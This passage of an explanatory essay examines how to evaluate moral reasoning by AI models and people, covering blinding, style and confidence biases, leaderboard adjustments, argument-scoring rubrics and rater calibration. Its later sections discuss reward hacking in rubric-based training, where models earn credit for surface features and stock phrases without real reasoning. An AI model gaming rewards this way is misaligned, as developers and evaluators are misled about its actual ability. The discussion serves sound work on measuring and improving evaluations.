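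Other studies find weaker effects or none. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 readers a short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although readers thought the stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did find that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative British sample, but it describes earlier results as mixed. AI judges need blinding too, since *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found them more biased than people against creative writing with an AI label. The size of the effect is uncertain, but hiding a label takes very little effort.

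### Moral reasoning without a name attached

When raters can't see the source, they often prefer an AI's moral reasoning. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. For each act, the researchers paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's first answer. They showed the pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning AI, and counterbalanced which answer appeared on the left.

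On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. They judged GPT-4 more intelligent in about three more pairs than they did the student. They also judged it more trustworthy, fair and virtuous, but not more compassionate.

Blinding removed the author's name from this comparison but left much of the style. Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", but GPT-4's answers were still a quarter longer on average. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the whole preference to style. The students were also beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with an expert.

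Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

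In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that the columnist, Appiah, reached after long thought, so a crowd that doesn't know the source isn't necessarily a better judge than he is. Terwiesch added that it is hard to separate the appeal of an AI's advice from its delivery.

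Terwiesch's own team had tried to make the writing styles similar by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In a blind pilot study, laypeople then chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, a panel of ethicists and clergy 55.5%, and business students 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant, though just 11 experts compared the advice. An earlier study without any imitation had found similar results, so the imitation may not explain these narrow leads.

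### The cues that remain

Hiding an answer's source still leaves raters with other cues, such as how confident the answer sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied this confidence by giving the models hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Separate groups of people then rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and judged their assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

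Raters gave higher quality ratings to answers that seemed more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. They missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

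These results don't isolate tone completely, because the instructions changed what the answers contained as well as how they sounded. The models also refused to answer far more often when told to be cautious, so the main analysis excludes refusals. A later study by Lee and colleagues, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises, found that AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Hosking's results may differ because the models were told to respond as if unfamiliar with the topic, which made them sound ignorant. A person may forgive "I'm not sure" from a writer who clearly knows the subject. Reward models seem to penalise hedging more, since their accuracy fell sharply when Fein and colleagues added one hedging phrase to correct answers.

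Citations can make people trust an answer more than they should. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when the links were random, though relevant links raised it more, and five citations raised it no more than one.

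Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and a check meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less, perhaps because they checked the ones they already doubted. AI judges may also trust citations without checking them, and *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this by adding book references, web links and quotations from famous people to answers.

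Much of the evidence on formatting comes from public leaderboards, where users vote between two anonymous answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site. An answer with considerably more bold text than its rival (one standard deviation more) had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which model wrote it and for other formatting. The figure fell to 11% when the analysis also adjusted for length and vocabulary.

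Bold text was much less strongly linked to winning in longer conversations than after a single question. This may be because users who keep talking read more closely, or because they already differed from other users. The link was strongest for questions about politics and law, which is a little worrying for philosophy, although the estimates for individual topics are imprecise.

Style can influence individual raters even when its average effect is small, because opposite tastes cancel out in the average, as opposite position habits do. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that, among answers they judge equally accurate, users differ most in how much they like links, emoji and tables, followed by hedging and length. For example, 46% of users dislike emoji.

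### Removing style before the rating

Stripping the formatting is the simplest remedy. A short program can delete bold type, headings and emoji and turn bullet points into ordinary lines without changing the words. This also hides clues about the source, since models have recognisable layouts. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that ChatGPT tends to use headings and put key points in bold, while many of Claude's answers contain neither. But some answers depend on their layout. If an answer numbers its premises and later refers to the third by number, the numbers have to stay so that the rater can follow the argument. Stripping the formatting does even more damage to tables and computer code.

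Evaluators can match length by setting a limit before the answers are written or by cutting them afterwards. Aharoni and colleagues asked GPT-4 for at most 600 characters and adjusted the line spacing to disguise the remaining difference. Ding and colleagues cut every answer to three sentences. A limit set in advance tests which model argues better in a small space, not which argues better overall. Cutting afterwards is worse, because the person who cuts decides which arguments raters see. The hedged answer about barely worthwhile lives needs more words than the confident one because it contains an objection and a distinction. At equal length, it would have to drop one of them, or the confident answer would need padding.

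Rewriting both answers in the same plain style goes further, since it can also change their tone. Here is how it might work for the two answers:

| | Original | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | No. Even a life barely worth living is a gift to the person who lives it, and a gift wrongs nobody. | It is not wrong. The life is good for the person who lives it, so creating that person wrongs nobody. |
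| Hedged answer | I'm far from certain about this. By that reasoning, wouldn't a huge population of barely tolerable lives be better than a small, flourishing one? It may also matter whether we are adding an extra person or having a worse-off child when a better-off one was possible. So perhaps sometimes. | It may sometimes be wrong. The same reasoning would favour a huge population of barely tolerable lives over a small, flourishing one. Adding an extra person may also differ from having a worse-off child when a better-off one was possible. |

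The plain versions are easier to compare, but the editor has changed the hedged answer by turning a rhetorical question into a firm objection. The confident answer never explains why an act that wrongs nobody can't be wrong, and an editor may be tempted to supply the missing premise. That would repair the argument, but it might also hurt the answer, because having a worse-off child when a better-off one was possible looks like a counterexample to the premise.

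An editor who rewrites answers in a plain style should keep each answer's level of confidence and express it in similar words. "I'm far from certain about this" adds little to "may", so the editor can cut it. "Sometimes" has to stay because it is the answer's conclusion, and "may" has to stay because it shows how strongly the answer supports that conclusion. On a question this contested, doubt is arguably warranted and a flat "no" claims too much, so giving both answers the same level of confidence would hide a real difference in quality. Editing for clarity raises a similar problem, because an editor who untangles a muddled argument gives its author credit for work the author didn't do.

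An editor who doesn't know who wrote the answers should rewrite both, even if one is already plain. Two other people can then list the claims, one working from the originals and the other from the rewrites, and the evaluator can reject any rewrite whose list doesn't match its original's. An AI model can do the rewriting cheaply, but it may fill gaps in the reasoning unnoticed. It may also bring both answers closer to the machine-written style that AI judges favour.

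The effect of rewriting an answer can be hard to interpret, as an experiment in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) shows. The researchers collected justifications for choices in moral dilemmas from people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 generation. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, raters agreed more with the models' justifications than with people's. This preference disappeared when the researchers had an AI shorten one model's justifications and add typing errors to make them look human. They suggest that linguistic quality had influenced the raters, but the shorter versions may also have lost some of the reasoning. That possibility is hard to dismiss because neither length nor typing errors predicted agreement in their other analyses.

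An evaluator can counterbalance tone instead of removing it. Each argument appears in a confident version and a hesitant version, and raters always compare the confident version of one argument with the hesitant version of the other. Suppose the argument from the originally hedged answer wins 62% of the time in the confident tone and 45% in the hesitant one. The log-odds are about 0.49 and −0.20. Half the difference, 0.35, is the effect of tone, and the average, 0.14, is the argument's advantage, so tone matters more here than the arguments do. This design needs four rewrites that all preserve the reasoning, and it still can't show how much of the preference for a confident tone is a mistake.

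### Adjusting for style after the rating

Public leaderboards leave the answers alone and adjust the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how one of the best-known leaderboards began doing this in 2024. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model in the same way as the position term:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

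$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the models that wrote the answers, $z$ measures how the answers differ in style, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. Separate terms cover headings, lists and bold text. Fitting this statistical model to all the votes estimates every score and weight at once.

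With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. The adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

Regression is easy to run and can't damage an argument, but it can attribute the effect of merit to style. Suppose that each extra objection in an answer takes 100 words to explain and raises the answer's log-odds of winning by 0.5, and that voters don't care about length. The model has no term for objections, so it attributes the whole gain to length. Adjusting for length would erase the entire lead of an AI that usually raises one more good objection than its rival. The votes could look exactly the same if voters simply liked long answers, and in that case the adjustment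 would be right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with quality, for example when an answer spells out its reasoning step by step.

In the French data, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. To see whether the new order was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, the ranking adjusted for formatting 0.70, and the fully adjusted ranking 0.64. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. The researchers recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right as long as nobody knows which is more accurate.

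### Checking whether the blinding held

The main objection to blinding is that raters often recognise AI prose anyway. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, people paid a bonus for each correct guess identified the source of a justification 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They thought long answers without typing errors or first-person pronouns were machine-written. After the restyling, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

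Raters may be able to recognise a source without thinking about it while they rate. When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants, after they had rated ten pairs of answers, who they thought had written them, only 2.5% suggested a non-human source. Participants were then told that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked which, and 80.1% got more than half right. The first question may have missed vague suspicions, because its listed options were all groups of students, with a space to name some other source. Even so, most participants seem to have rated the answers without suspecting a machine. Today's raters have read far more AI text and would probably suspect one sooner.

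Evaluators can measure how well the source was hidden by asking raters to guess who wrote the answers. Raters should submit all their ratings first, then say in their own words who they think wrote the answers, and only then choose between named sources and state how sure they are. Asking after every item would show how suspicion develops, but from the second item on, raters would know that evaluators were interested in the source. Evaluators can instead ask a separate group to guess after every item.

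When both answers come from AI, the useful question to ask raters is which model or company wrote each one, especially if the raters work for one of the companies. Comparing their guesses for original and rewritten answers would also show how much the style revealed the source.

Accurate guesses alone don't show that the source influenced the ratings. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. They describe this as a bias against AI, but people may also have guessed "AI" because they disagreed with what they read. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. One of its tests uses an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing whether a human or an AI had written each one. Other participants saw randomly assigned author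 labels, which helps show how beliefs about the author affect ratings.

Evaluators can combine the two kinds of evidence to estimate how much bias remains despite blinding. Suppose raters guess the source correctly 70% of the time, and a guess affects them as much as a label. In the advice experiment, true labels lowered the AI's share of choices by about 7 percentage points. Correct guesses would lower it by the same amount and wrong guesses would raise it by that much, for a net loss of about 3 points. The real loss may be smaller, because a guess is less certain than a label. But GPT-4's advice won only 53.7% of the blind choices, and 3 points is most of its 3.7-point lead over an even split.

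## Scoring the reasoning apart from the conclusion

Blinding can hide who wrote an answer and some of its style, but the rater still has to see what the answer concludes. A rater who believes that creating a barely worthwhile life wrongs nobody may score an answer higher for confidently agreeing, before weighing its argument. One remedy is to have raters score only the argument, with a separate mark for each quality of a good argument. This works only if people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how good an argument for it is.

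### Judging an objection without settling the question

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the idea with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob objects, first, that trolley cases make people feel that things other than consequences matter and, second, that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Alice and Bob may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can agree that the trolley objection is more central to the theory and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute, because it doesn't rely on intuition. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice was defending the theory only for finite cases.

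The evidence for the general claim is mostly informal. Cooper and colleagues point out that few large philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks concentrate on teaching arguments. An experiment summarised by OpenTrain tested a narrower judgment more directly. Language models produced counterexamples to definitions of philosophical concepts, and human experts and an AI judge decided which were valid. The experts agreed moderately well with one another on individual counterexamples, and the AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts, although it accepted about twice as many as they did.

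To study richer arguments, Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each of which defends a position in ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics or a similar field. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
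| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. A critique that gets 0.8 for strength against claims with a centrality of 0.5 refutes 40% of the position. Raters often can't say how much of the product should come from centrality and how much from strength. An objection that a voting system fails an unimportant test could be a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product. The overall score starts from the product, and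 raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques object that the argument has an "ought" hidden in its premises, but they blame different premises:

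| | Blames the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes | Blames the premise that all her beliefs are true |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Two critiques of an argument about Aunt Dahlia reach the same conclusion but blame different premises. One blames the premise that she holds a moral belief. It fails, because that premise is just a fact about her, like the fact that she owns a hat. The other critique blames the premise that all her beliefs are true. It is stronger, because that premise implies that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. A rater who scored the critiques by whether the conclusion was right would give them equal marks. The AI model Claude Opus 4 made roughly this mistake when it gave the failed critique 0.9 for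 strength and 0.9 overall, on the grounds that the belief has moral content.

Some of the scoring rules also keep tone and reputation from affecting the score. A critique gets the same strength rating whether it calls a claim wrong or says the claim may not hold, as long as its reasons are the same. It gets no credit for saying that most philosophers reject a view. Under these rules, the hedged answer about barely worthwhile lives would not be rated weaker for admitting doubt.

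### How closely the raters agreed

To test how well raters agreed, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's scores before giving their own. Cooper, who had rated most of the dataset, didn't know which critiques were in the test, but the others usually did. The raters then discussed their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They could revise a score if an argument persuaded them, but not merely because others disagreed.

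The table shows how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings, as a range from the closest person to the furthest. Distances can run from 0, for identical ratings, to 1. For a reasonably clear critique, half the distance comes from the overall score, a fifth from centrality times strength, and the rest from the other scores.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 critiques that all six people rated |
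|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Ratings after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Many of the large early disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Others came from simple mistakes, such as misjudging by eye what share of a critique was correct. After the raters discussed their scores, nearly all of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely on how strong the critique was. The method is meant to produce this kind of agreement, but this is one critique, and the raters agreed after discussing it.

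Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was over a critique of a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removes at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. The two raters furthest apart differ by about 0.40 on the measure in the table.

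The last disagreement was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by moving households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about how much credit to give an objection that anyone making the proposal has presumably already considered. Their overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

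### Other reasons the raters might agree

Discussion can make people conform even when they try not to. A persuasive rater also pulls the final average towards their own first ratings, and then looks accurate when measured against it. The first ratings are therefore better evidence than the final ones, and they still agree, though less closely. Across the larger dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that three other raters differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 for GPT-5 on the same critiques.

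The raters were also few and probably alike. Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings. A later version of the dataset, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), lists all four main raters at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People with similar training can share blind spots, which agreement among them would not reveal. The raters may also have agreed about most of the conclusions. The study has no comparable figures for agreement on conclusions, so it can't show how much less contentious the arguments were. A better test would recruit committed defenders and opponents of each position and compare their disagreement about the conclusion with their disagreement about the strength of the arguments.

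Easy cases probably account for some of the agreement, since many of the critiques were plainly bad and the average overall score was only a little above 0.3. The raters found strength hard to score between about 0.2 and 0.8, where they sometimes couldn't find any concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3. The comparisons that matter most for training a reward model are between arguments of similar quality, and a difference of that size could easily decide them.

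Raters also saw the source of some early critiques, and even after the team hid the sources, it was often obvious when an AI had written one. Models had written a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's long ones were almost always strong. A rater or an AI judge could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style.

More seriously, some scores depend on what the rater believes about the conclusion. If a critique makes a claim that nobody can settle, the rater scores its correctness by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose a critique makes two equally important claims, one undisputed and the other that a huge population of barely tolerable lives would be worse than a small, flourishing one. A rater who follows the instructions perfectly will give the critique 0.95 for correctness if they are 90% sure of the disputed claim, but 0.6 if they are 20% sure.

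Ratings of strength have a similar problem. Cooper and colleagues tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but acknowledged that their own intuitions influenced their ratings, and that people's intuitions about examples tend to correlate with their views about conclusions. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, though they noted that the result might have been different with other raters.

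One of their cases comes from the same area of ethics as the question about barely worthwhile lives. A text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this argument relies on the person-affecting view that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, the choice harms nobody because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find the view attractive at first, but it has implications that many find hard to accept. The critique looks strong if raters go by the view's initial appeal and weaker if they also consider the objections. The raters tried to balance the two but didn't always agree on how much weight to give each. Anyone who scores the confident answer faces the same choice, since "a gift wrongs nobody" relies on a similar idea.

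A correlation between people's conclusions and how strong they rate the arguments wouldn't prove bias. Some people reject a position because they have met a strong objection to it, so they would naturally rate that objection as strong. An evaluator could record each rater's view of the position first and then show objections that none of the raters has seen before. If opponents of the position still rated these objections as stronger than its defenders did, the objections couldn't have caused the difference in views, although the two groups might differ in other relevant beliefs.

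This also affects what AI judges' scores on the dataset mean. In the tests from September 2025, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 when ranking critiques of the same position, compared with 0.173 for random guessing, and letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score only about 85. The best models were well below that in August, though Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach it in about a year. A model with a score of 85 would rate arguments as these experts do, and would probably reproduce their intuitions as well.

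### Scoring the considerations in a moral dilemma

Another way to set the conclusion aside is to list the considerations a good answer should discuss, whichever side it takes. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a sign of affection. Another is whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

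Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every rubric. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets. Two human experts who independently graded the same responses agreed far more often than chance would predict, so judgments of this kind can be fairly consistent.

About 39% of the criteria are about identifying the relevant considerations and 37% about reasoning clearly and logically. The remaining 24% concern the outcome, such as whether the advice is useful and harmless. These outcome criteria can make the score depend on the conclusion, because penalising harmful advice requires a view on what is harmful, which may be what is in dispute.

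The researchers tested whether the rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly chosen side, and another group wrote one for the opposite side. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the averages would be about as close even if every rubric were biased. Suppose each rubric adds 0.2 to the score of whichever side its author prefers. Because the sides were assigned randomly, each group would argue for the preferred side in about half the dilemmas, so the bias would raise both averages about equally. A more informative test would measure the gap between the two sides within each dilemma and compare it with the gap between two good arguments for the same side.

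### The wording of a criterion

The researchers' tests of AI models against these rubrics produced underwhelming scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the shortfall came from how the experts had worded the criteria. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include, without being tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and rewrite those that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In total, 5,043 criteria (44%) were changed.

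The average score of 13 AI models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, and each model gained between 17 and 21 points. The responses had not changed, so the increase came entirely from the criteria.

Small differences in wording can affect whether a response meets a criterion. Zhu and Lazar also had AI models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. They found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and an AI-written one made the same or nearly the same point, and scored both against the same response. The responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the AI-written ones. The gap was still 4 points among the pairs with the closest wording. The human criteria often added a requirement, with a word like "honestly", or combined two demands in one criterion.

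A rubric's wording is therefore a framing, and changing it can change the result even when the answers stay the same. But the two versions aren't equivalent, because the rewritten criteria usually require less, and it is hard to say which version measures moral reasoning better. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten rubrics, less than three points below the best model. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the new criteria may be so easy to meet that they don't distinguish good reasoning from mediocre. The benchmark's researchers had also asked experts to write deliberately weak arguments, and the original rubrics gave good, middling and weak arguments significantly different scores. Scoring the same arguments with the rewritten rubrics would show whether those rubrics also separate the three levels.

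The 44% is also uncertain because it depends on an AI judge. Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of the three models they compared. A more lenient model would presumably have rewritten fewer criteria.

The rewording changed the models' scores more than their ranking. The top three and the bottom three stayed in the same order. In the middle, where the scores were close, GPT-5.4 rose from ninth to fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth. A rubric is therefore more reliable for comparing how well two systems reason than for judging whether a single system reasons well.

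Who writes the rubric also matters. Zhu and Lazar compared criteria that appeared only in the human rubrics with criteria that appeared only in the AI-written ones. About 36% of the human-only criteria concerned consequences, compared with 15% of the AI-only criteria. The AI-only criteria were slightly more likely to concern uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective (14%, against 11%). These shares are rough because AI models matched and labelled the criteria, but an answer that dwells on consequences would probably score higher under the human rubrics.

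### The confident and hedged answers on a short rubric

Here is how the two answers about barely worthwhile lives might do on a rubric with five criteria:

| Criterion | Confident answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason that bears on the question | Yes | Yes |
| Raises or answers a serious objection | No | Yes |
| Separates cases that may need different answers | No | Yes |
| Reaches a conclusion that its reasons support | Depends on the rater | Depends on the rater |
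| Gives a definite answer | Yes | No |

Whether a rater thinks the reasons support the conclusion depends on whether they accept the confident answer's missing premise, that an act that wrongs nobody can't be wrong. A rater who accepts it may supply it without noticing and find the argument complete. The same rater won't be persuaded by the hedged answer's example of having a worse-off child when a better-off one was possible, because the worse-off child isn't wronged either. A rater who thinks this choice can be wrong will see a gap in the confident answer and good support for "sometimes" in the hedged one.

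An answer's score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. The next table gives each answer's score, which is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. In the last column, giving a definite answer counts three times as much as each of the other criteria.

| The rater's view | Equal weights | Triple weight for a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| An act can be wrong without wronging anyone | Confident 40%, hedged 80% | Confident 57%, hedged 57% |
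| An act that wrongs nobody can't be wrong | Confident 60%, hedged 60% | Confident 71%, hedged 43% |

Every rater here is careful, and they agree on four of the five criteria, but the hedged answer can win clearly, tie or lose clearly depending on one moral belief and one weight. Someone who thinks the question has a simple answer will naturally want a rubric that rewards definite answers, so a view about the conclusion can also influence the weights.

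More specific criteria would leave less to the rater. For example, a criterion could require an answer to discuss the objection about a huge population of barely tolerable lives. But the rubric's author would then have decided in advance that the objection matters, and the criterion would be tied to one line of argument, which the generality rule forbids. "Raises or answers a serious objection" follows the rule, but raters must decide what is serious, so their own views can affect the score. A rater who reads the confident answer literally, for instance, might say that the population objection misses its target, since the answer claims only that creating such a life isn't wrong, not that a world with more of them would be better.

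Raters can reduce the problem by taking the disputed premise as given. They can judge whether the conclusion would follow if an act that wrongs nobody could not be wrong, and whether the answer states and defends that premise, rather than whether the conclusion is well supported. People on both sides should be able to agree that the conclusion would follow, and that the confident answer neither states nor defends the premise. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, take a similar approach with AI models, testing whether a model can apply a moral principle and lay out the steps to a verdict. They note that most evaluations of moral reasoning measure a model's values instead. *MOREBENCH* likewise includes 150 dilemmas with criteria for reasoning within one of five moral theories, whether or not the theory is right. However, these scores don't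 show which principle is better, which is often the main question in philosophy.

Writing the rubric before anyone reads the answers also helps. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised responses and discussed AI's role in philosophy. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned something about what philosophy requires, or they may have changed their standard because AI had met the old one. A rubric written in advance prevents such shifts within one round of rating, though not between rounds.

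### When rubric scores become training rewards

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on questions without checkable answers. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the training process rewards the model for a high total. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

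Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A response earns credit for each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids. With the triple weight above, training would push a model towards definite answers, even if the developers meant only to reward good arguments.

This can happen even with equal weights. Many systems score each criterion by the judge's probability of saying "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap in scores between meeting and missing a criterion can then vary from one criterion to another, even when the judge tells the two cases apart correctly. Suppose the score for giving a definite answer rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when a response meets the criterion, but the score for raising a serious objection rises only from 0.4 to 0.7. With equal weights, giving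 a definite answer adds three times as much to the reward as raising the objection. If this gap is larger for surface features than for the quality of reasoning, which seems likely, rubrics will tend to over-reward surface features.

Results from one training run fit that worry. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model on about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria. The model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 during training, then declined. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and factual accuracy remained unmet. The prompts tested how well a model follows complicated instructions, so the pattern might differ for philosophy, but a model could plausibly learn to write "one might object that" long before it learns to find a good objection.

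Besides favouring certain positions in a list of scores, judges can give credit for things that aren't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a check in which researchers remove the evidence that a criterion requires and see whether the judge still awards the point. An evaluator could delete the sentence about the worse-off child from the hedged answer and rescore it. If the answer still gets credit for separating cases, the judge is probably rewarding it for sounding thoughtful.

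*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) scores responses with a statistical model from educational testing instead of adding up assigned points. The model treats the pattern of criteria a response meets as evidence of its underlying quality. On a set of mostly medical and scientific tasks, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than a standard training method. It assumes that all the criteria are signs of the same quality. That may be close enough to true in medicine, but on a moral question, answers with the same conclusion may tend to meet the same group of criteria. The quality the model infers could then partly be agreement with that conclusion.

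The same risk arises when developers check a rubric against expert opinion. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a rubric as a reward only after it reproduces the ranking that experts prefer. The pilot task was rewriting search queries, where an expert's overall preference is a sensible standard. On a conceptual question, experts may prefer answers whose conclusions they share, and a rubric that developers adjust to match those preferences will reward the favoured conclusion as if it were good reasoning. Developers could reduce this risk by checking the rubric only on pairs of answers that reach the same conclusion, so that experts can't prefer one answer for its conclusion.

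## Testing and training raters on questions with known answers

A rater may give an argument a high mark because they admire the reasoning or because they agree with the conclusion. To help tell which, an evaluator can give the same rater calibration tasks, such as arguments that are plainly invalid whether or not one agrees with their conclusions.

Evaluators use calibration tasks in four ways. Screening excludes raters who do badly. Training shows raters which answers were right so that they can improve. Weighting lets everyone rate but gives more influence to those who did well. Monitoring mixes calibration tasks into the real work to catch raters who tire or whose standards drift. Training needs separate tasks, because a rater who has been told the answer to a task will pass it later regardless of skill.

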